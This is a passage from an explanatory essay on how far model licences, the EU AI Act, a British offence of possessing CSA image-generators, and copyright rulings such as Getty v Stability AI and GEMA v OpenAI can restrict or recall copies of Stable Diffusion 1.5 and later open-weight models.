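Civitai could delete models only from its own site, but a licence's terms cover, at least on paper, every copy of a model, wherever it is stored. A quantized copy is still subject to the licence even though its hash no longer matches the original's. The licence lets people copy and use the weights on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them may be infringing copyright, breaching a contract or both.

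In principle, a developer could write a licence that requires people to stop using an old version. The first Stable Diffusion licence had a similar term.

### What the Stable Diffusion 1.x licence requires

The 1.x versions came with CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, a type of licence that restricts what people may use a model for. This one lets anyone copy, alter and share the model without paying, and build commercial services on it, but it forbids 11 kinds of use, including breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, and harassing people.

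Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence doesn't include pornography in its list of banned uses, so a user may make lawful adult images. The list doesn't mention sexual images of real people either, though a victim could point to the bans on harassment and unlawful use. It clearly forbids CSAM, so people who make CSAM with the model have been breaking its licence all along, and a stricter licence on a successor would hardly change their legal position.

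Anyone who shares the model or a derivative must include the same restrictions in their own terms, pass on a copy of the licence and mark the files they changed. "Derivative" is defined broadly enough to cover even a new model trained on images the old one generated so that it performs similarly. So a merge of several fine-tunes of 1.5 should still carry the 2022 restrictions, whatever its maker calls it.

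In clause 7, the licensor reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. A games company can do this because its game connects to its servers. A weights file doesn't connect to a server, so the licensor has no way to exercise this legal right over a downloaded copy.

### The duty to use the latest version

The same clause ends: "You shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model."

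The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, says this sentence came from BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM. BigScience wanted to prepare for a critical failure that could cause unforeseen harm. If that happened, users would have to make reasonable efforts to move to a version that fixed it. Some people objected that the wording could oblige users to pay the cost of every update, even one that made the model worse.

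Yannic Kilcher, the creator of GPT-4chan, proposed a licence without the duty to try to use the latest version, and Stability AI adopted it for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Clause 7 of Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) keeps the right to restrict use remotely but no longer mentions electronic updates or the latest version. SDXL came out under a licence of the same name, Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2023).

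The new licence is dated 24 November 2022, so Stability AI dropped the duty to update just as it was releasing 2.0, its first filtered successor and a safer version for people to update to. Users disliked 2.0, and keeping the duty would probably have made them angrier without getting many of them to switch.

Later licences dropped the requirement to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, but it remains in the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so users of 1.5 are still supposed to comply. It is far from clear what that requires. Stability AI trained 2.0 from scratch with a different text encoder, so a user could argue that it was a different model and not a newer version of "the Model". The user could also point out that the copyright notice on the 1.x licence names Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and "contributors", not Stability AI. If 2.0 made their pictures of people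 worse, they could say that switching was not reasonable. BigScience's purpose in writing the requirement would favour a narrow reading, under which it applies only after a serious failure. Someone could reply that CSAM in the training data was such a failure.

Even if a court accepted that reply, the licensor would have to find out that a hobbyist had the model, prove that they were running the old version, and show that they hadn't tried to switch in order to enforce the duty against them. This would cost far more than the licensor could recover from one hobbyist, and there may be thousands of them.

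The duty could have had more effect on companies. A business that openly offers 1.5 to its customers is easy to find, and its lawyers read licences. It might have updated to avoid a dispute, which would have moved its customers to the newer version and reduced ordinary use of the old one, perhaps substantially. The duty would have had little effect on people running the model at home for purposes the licence already forbade.

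No licensor appears to have invoked the duty.

### Permission that the developer cannot take back

A developer could also try to end people's permission to use the old version. The 1.x licence prevents this for anyone who keeps to its terms, because the copyright permission it grants is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". If the developer sued such a user anyway, the user could cite the licence as a defence.

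The wording follows the Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use to publish language models, and the RAIL Initiative compares the two. A developer can publish its next model under stricter terms, or offer the same files under a new licence, but people who received the files under Apache keep the permission they had. The MIT licence, another common choice, does not contain the word "irrevocable", but it has no end date and no cancellation clause, so lawyers generally treat it as permanent for people who already rely on it.

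Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had little legal force because the licence allows people to share copies "in any medium". Whoever re-uploaded the model did not need Runway's agreement, provided they passed on the terms. Meta was in a stronger position when LLaMA leaked, because it had licensed the weights only to approved researchers.

The irrevocable licence makes it lawful to keep old versions available after the publisher has left. One person who mirrors SDXL on Hugging Face cites the licence's permission to redistribute, includes its full text and offers to cooperate with reasonable requests from the rights holder.

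The permission is "subject to the terms and conditions", so someone who uses the model to harass people can't rely on it. The patent permission also ends if the user brings a patent lawsuit over the model. Neither limit depends on the model's age or on whether a safer one exists.

Stability AI later moved to licences that it can end. The termination clause in its non-commercial licence of December 2023 required users to delete the model and anything made from it once the agreement ended. The Community License of July 2024 (Stability AI, 2024), which covers Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, has the same requirement.

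| | Open RAIL-M | Open RAIL++-M | Stability AI Community License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, SDXL Turbo |
| Copyright permission | Irrevocable | Irrevocable | Revocable |
| Duty to use the latest version | Yes | No | No |
| Rules on use | Fixed list | Fixed list | A policy that the company can update |
| Duty to delete the model | None | None | When the agreement ends |

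Stability AI may terminate the free licence for Stable Diffusion 3.5 if a user breaks its terms. A user who sues the company for infringing their intellectual property through the model loses the licence on the day they file. The licence also ends automatically once a user's annual revenue passes $1 million, and they then have to ask for a paid one.

Stability AI's *Select a license*, a page for customers, describes the licence as revocable "if you violate its terms", rather than at will. The licence text is less reassuring, because it defines the models it covers by reference to a web page that Stability AI can edit. Read literally, this might mean that removing a model from the page takes it out of the licence, though a court could well refuse to read it so harshly.

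Other developers have similar terms. Meta's Llama 3 licence lets Meta terminate the agreement if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. Black Forest Labs treats downloading FLUX.1 [dev], one of its image models, as acceptance of its licence. According to a copy of the licence on Hugging Face, anyone who doesn't agree must stop using the model immediately.

A duty to delete is the closest a licence comes to a recall, but it works on one user at a time and relies on that user to obey. Stability AI asks commercial users to register, so it could send a demand to some businesses by name. If copyright turned out not to protect weights, Stability AI could enforce the terms only against people who had agreed to them, not against someone who simply got the file from a friend.

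### The ban on sexual content in July 2025

Stability AI's Community License requires users to follow the company's acceptable use policy "as may be updated from time to time", which lets the company change the rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), a new version that took effect on 31 July 2025, banned sexually explicit content, including content about sexual acts between adults. The ban applied to people running the weights on their own computers under the company's Community, Enterprise or non-commercial research licences.

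The rules changed for people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion 3.5 the previous autumn, though their files stayed the same. Changing the rules is the closest a developer of an open-weight model comes to updating copies that people already have. It changes only what they are allowed to do, as the model could still produce whatever it had produced before.

The change also weakened an earlier promise. In July 2024, after complaints about the licence for Stable Diffusion 3, Stability AI told users in its *License Update* that it would "never ask you to delete" their images or fine-tunes, except in cases of illegal activity or clear violations of the licence or use policy. A hobbyist who made an erotic fine-tune that month may have thought it was safe, but continuing to use it after July 2025 would fall within the exception.

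Civitai responded two days before the policy took effect. In Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the company announced several restrictions on the newer models:

- Users could no longer run Stability AI's "Core Models", which include Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, on Civitai's own image generator.
- The generator also stopped running 563 LoRAs, merges and other derivatives of those models.
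- Civitai would remove all images rated R or above that people had made with them, fewer than 6,000 in total. Uploaders had seven days to save theirs.
- Users could not post new images of that kind.

Civitai then told users that Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and derivatives of SDXL "remain fully usable" for generating and hosting sexual content.

Stability AI's *Core Models* (2025) lists the models that the Community License covers, and neither Stable Diffusion 1.5 nor SDXL is among them. Models not on the list stay under their own licences. SDXL's licence grants irrevocable permission with a fixed list of restrictions, so Stability AI could not add a ban on pornography to copies that people already held. It had even less power over 1.5, which Runway had published.

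Civitai's narrower reading of the policy is probably right, though no court has tested it. The policy's opening is addressed to anyone who uses "any Stability AI Technology", which could support a broader reading. But a company can't normally add conditions to an irrevocable licence by publishing a policy that the licence never mentions, and where the policy covers weights on users' own computers, it names only the newer licences.

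The ban's coverage looks odd from a safety point of view. It applies to SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, because Turbo is a Core Model, but SDXL itself is not, so a user who wants explicit pictures can use the slower model. Version 1.5 has the fewest safeguards of all the models and one of the least restrictive licences. The new policy made old models legally safer than new ones for a website that hosts lawful pornography.

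A licence can push people back towards an earlier version. The RAIL Initiative warned that when a developer moves widely used software from a permissive licence to one with use restrictions, some users may refuse the latest version or build on an earlier one.

Few people can have gone back to older models because of the policy, since Civitai described the 563 derivatives as having "historically seen very limited use". Its ban on models of real people two months earlier had affected far more models. The derivatives also remained available for download, so the policy ended their use only on one company's servers. Most people making sexual images on Civitai were presumably using the older models already, and the new policy gave them one more reason to keep using them.

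Stability AI has since replaced the policy again. The current version is dated 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. People with copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 have to follow the new rules, while the August 2022 rules still apply to 1.5.

### Who enforces the terms, and against whom

Open RAIL licences leave it unclear who can enforce them. Anyone who passes the model on must include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision", but the licence does not specify by whom. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass people online. Mitchell says he does not know whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether the company would have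 to sue, or whether BigScience could sue the company if it didn't.

The question matters in practice for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its derivatives often build on the work of many successive makers. A woman harmed by a picture from a merge of three fine-tunes would have to work out who owns the rights at each step. The owners might be anonymous, or might have made their fine-tunes to produce such pictures. Even the rights to the original 1.5 model were the subject of a disagreement between Runway and Stability AI.

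American courts sometimes let people enforce a contract they didn't sign, if the parties intended them to benefit. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, made this argument against the television maker Vizio over a licence for free software. Mitchell suggests a similar question could arise for a victim under Open RAIL. A victim might well do better under ordinary laws on harassment or intimate images, which don't depend on the licence.

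There is almost no record of developers enforcing licence terms against individual users. The RAIL Initiative illustrates its advice with hypothetical cases, in which the developer first contacts the user, then asks the hosting site to take the model down, and goes to court only in exceptional cases. No developer of Stable Diffusion appears to have sued a user for breaking the use restrictions. Developers may have sent private warnings, which would leave no public record. But if they had regularly sued people who misused their models, others would have heard about it, since publicity is the main reason to bring such a lawsuit.

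Victims have sued the developers instead. In July 2026, more people joined a class action against Stability AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over sexual images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*).

It would be a mistake to conclude that licences do nothing. Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat can deter people surprisingly well, at least those whom someone can identify and hold to account. A rough way to put this is that a user has a reason to comply if

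p × L > b

where p is the chance of facing a claim, L is the loss if that happens, and b is what the user gains by breaking the terms. Suppose a company would gain $20,000 by ignoring a licence, with a 10 per cent chance of a dispute that would cost it $500,000. Its expected loss is $50,000, so it should comply. An anonymous user with a one in 10,000 chance of facing a $5,000 claim has an expected loss of 50 cents.

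Civitai's response in July 2025 fits the first case. The site restricted hundreds of derivatives and removed thousands of pictures before the deadline, apparently without Stability AI needing to sue. The RAIL Initiative points out that hosting sites can't risk keeping unlawful material, which also gives them a reason to act on complaints about licences. A developer that finds a derivative published without the required restrictions can ask the site to take it down.

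That power is most useful against careless uploaders. Re-uploading 1.5 with its licence attached is allowed, so it gives the developer no breach to act on. An uploader who leaves out the licence text can usually fix the problem by adding it.

Mitchell outlines a stronger licence that would clearly bind users to the restrictions, require developers to enforce them and report suspected violations to earlier developers in the chain, and let people harmed by misuse enforce the terms themselves. This might make companies check more carefully what their customers do with a model. But a developer could attach the licence only to models it had not yet released, and people who wanted to avoid it could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5 under its 2022 terms.

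## Laws on withdrawal, recall and possession

A law can bind people who never agreed to a licence and can apply to files they downloaded years ago. The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on developers, whereas a British offence passed in 2026 covers anyone who has a certain kind of image generator. Copyright law could make it unlawful to distribute an old checkpoint if courts decide that its weights contain copies of the training data.

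### Recall under the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal as a measure to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

The Act's definition of recall is weaker than the ordinary one. A measure only has to aim at getting copies back, so it can count as a recall even if it fails. The Act's definition of "deployer" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall under the Act wouldn't cover a hobbyist's copy at home.

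Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models inside them. But the Act uses the same words for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

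This is formally a request under Article 93, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of their use.

Open-source developers don't have to produce certain technical documents unless their model poses a systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 93 makes no exception for them. If a general-purpose model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

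Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably falls outside these rules anyway. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat an image generator as a general-purpose model only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. The developers of the 1.x versions reported 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion calculations a second, so

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

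Chips rarely run near full speed during training. At a third of full speed, the total is about 5.6 × 10²², a little over half the threshold.

Even if 1.5 did count, it would be hard to say who should recall it. Runway had deleted its page a year before the duties for general-purpose models began. The people who re-uploaded the model didn't develop it, so they don't fit the Act's definition of a provider. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the article with definitions added, notes that "making available" a model means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. That probably excludes someone who shares an old checkpoint as a hobby. Most people who adapt a checkpoint wouldn't become providers either, because the guidelines suggest that they would have to use more than a third of the original training computation. A LoRA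 trained on 20 photographs uses a tiny fraction of that.

### An order to a developer that doesn't hold the copies

The power is more likely to matter for a large language model released after the rules began. Suppose a million people have downloaded such a model and the Commission orders a recall. The developer could delete its official files, have cloud companies remove the model from their catalogues, and send the model's hash to hosting sites so they could find exact copies. It could also write to any companies that had registered to use the model.

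If 5,000 companies had registered and 4,000 of them deleted the model, that would help, since one company may serve thousands of customers. But the other 996,000 people and companies that downloaded the model could still have it, and fining the developer wouldn't disable any copies. The Commission would probably have to settle for asking the developer to take specific steps.

The Commission's power could have more effect before the weights are published. If a developer first offers a model only through its own servers, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, the Commission could restrict the release while the developer still controls every copy. A developer may also be more careful about publishing weights if it could later receive an order it can't fully obey.

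California's legislature faced the same difficulty with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down a model on a stranger's computer, and the final text covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". This made the duty possible to fulfil but excluded every downloaded copy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would not have affected Stable Diffusion 1.5 anyway, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, the narrower law California passed a year later, has no shutdown duty.

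### The British offence of possessing an image generator

Britain has made it a crime to possess certain models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the offence as UK-wide.

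The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this offence did not take effect then. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers choose when most of the Act's provisions start. The first group took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. In late July, the government's legislation website still marked section 72 as not in force.

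A CSA image-generator is a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a file of weights can qualify, but it is difficult to determine which weights do.

| File | Is it likely to count? |
|---|---|
| A LoRA trained on CSAM so that it will make more | Yes |
| A LoRA of one child, made for sexual images | Yes |
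| A merge that includes either of these | Probably, if its maker combined them for that purpose |
| A fine-tune for adult pornography that offenders also use | Probably not, without evidence that its maker intended it for CSAM |
| The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Probably not |

The original 1.5 can produce CSAM, and Thorn ranked it first among dedicated offenders, but the law's wording depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for. Its developers made it to draw almost anything. The CSAM in its training data doesn't change that, because nobody has suggested they included it deliberately. A prosecutor might argue that an offender who sets up 1.5 with particular add-ons and saved prompts has "adapted" it. This could make the offender's setup illegal without making everyone else's copy of 1.5 illegal.

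If the offence covered every model that could make CSAM, hobbyists who draw landscapes with 1.5 and researchers who keep it for comparison would be committing a crime. The narrower wording protects them, but it also means that the law applies mainly to derivatives and does not cover the base model.

People charged with possession have a defence if somebody sent them the file unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. The second defence could protect someone who downloads a merge called "Test model" without knowing what went into it. Other defences cover investigating crime and the work of the security services and Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

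Hosting sites have a separate exemption. A site doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes the file or disables access once it knows. The section doesn't require sites to search for such models. But a notice from the IWF identifying a particular LoRA would give the site this knowledge, and if the site ignored the notice, both the company and its managers could be prosecuted.

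The offence is unusual because it covers a copy on a private disk even if the person who made the model can no longer be found. Police still have to find the copy, and the same Act will help a little at the border, where officers will be able to require people they reasonably suspect of carrying CSAM to unlock their devices. Elsewhere, police are most likely to find these models when they search an offender's computer for images. The offence may then support a charge against someone who has deleted the images but still has a specialised model.

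The law firm Wiggin's summary, *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, covers another part of the Act, which makes it a crime to make or supply tools for "nudifying" people. The European Parliament voted in 2025 for an EU-wide offence covering AI systems designed or adapted mainly for child sexual abuse, as part of a wider revision of EU law. The American Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't ban keeping or sharing the model that made them.

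### Whether weights are copies of the training data

Copyright could affect old checkpoints regardless of what people use them for. If a file of weights is itself an unlawful copy of photographs or songs, their copyright owner may be able to stop others from distributing it. In November 2025, two courts considered whether weights were such a copy and reached opposite conclusions.

In the English case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI for training Stable Diffusion on its pictures. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its complaint about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported and distributed there.

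In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court accepted that an infringing copy can be purely electronic, so weights aren't exempt just because they're intangible. But she decided that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work at some point. She contrasted the model with a memory chip from an earlier case, which had counted as an infringing copy only while it briefly held a copy of the work. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs, so they weren't infringing copies.

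Slaughter and May, a law firm, concludes that importing a model into Britain is not secondary copyright infringement if the developer trained it abroad and its weights don't store the works used in training. On that view, people can share old Stable Diffusion checkpoints in Britain without infringing the copyright in the training pictures.

The judgment also shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible for an early version. Stability AI had announced the first release and linked to it, but the judge found that the company wasn't liable for the weights on CompVis' pages, because linking to them was not publishing them. Getty originally included version 1.5, which the judgment calls "unofficial", in its claim but later removed it.

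A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained song lyrics that users could extract. It held that memorising the lyrics in the model was an act of reproduction, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

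The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In London, both sides accepted that the weights did not store the pictures, so the judge never had to decide whether the model had memorised any. In Munich, the court found that the models had memorised the lyrics. Image models can also memorise, and in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. That is very few for a model trained on at least hundreds of millions of images, but the owner of one of the extracted images would have a better argument than Getty had.

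Neither ruling is final. The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when GEMA largely won a similar case against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de, says the Suno ruling isn't final either.

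If Getty wins its appeal, open-weight models would be affected most. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that weights enter Britain only when people can download them there, so a model hosted on foreign servers would presumably not infringe. After a Getty win, companies that distribute Stable Diffusion in Britain could face claims. Stability AI did not dispute that it had used some of Getty's pictures to train 2.0 and SDXL as well as 1.4, so the claims could apply equally to the filtered successors and the versions they were meant to replace.

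The Munich court's reasoning could also apply to anyone who stores a model that has memorised a song, because they might be storing a copy of the song. A rights holder could then demand that a German company or hosting site delete the weights, without involving the developer. Whether a version could face such a demand would depend on what it had memorised, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

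Winning a case against a developer still wouldn't retrieve the files. Getty won part of its trade mark claim against Stability AI because some generated pictures carried imitations of its watermarks. It then asked for a formal warning that disobeying the court's order could be punished as contempt. In a follow-up ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge thought the warning unnecessary, partly because "all versions of the relevant models have now been retired". That is consistent with the disappearance of Stable Diffusion 2.x from Hugging Face that autumn, though existing copies still worked.

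### Which copies each law can reach

| Law | Who has to act | Copies it can reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | The provider | Official copies, and those of businesses that cooperate | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 | The developer | Copies the developer controls | Vetoed in 2024 |
| British offence, supply | Uploaders, and hosts that know what a file is | Public copies of models made or adapted for CSAM | Passed, but not in force in late July 2026 |
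| British offence, possession | Anyone with a copy | Private copies of the same models, if police find them | The same |
| Copyright, English ruling | Nobody, if the weights never stored the works | None | Appealed |
| Copyright, Munich ruling | OpenAI, and perhaps others who store memorised works | Copies stored in Germany | Appealed |

Someone who keeps an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at home probably breaks none of these laws, unless courts extend the Munich reasoning to image models and private users. A government could ban possession of 1.5 by name, but that would criminalize the model's many lawful users. The ban would also need a definition that covered merges and quantized versions without covering every model derived even slightly from 1.5. The people it was aimed at already risk prison for the images they make.
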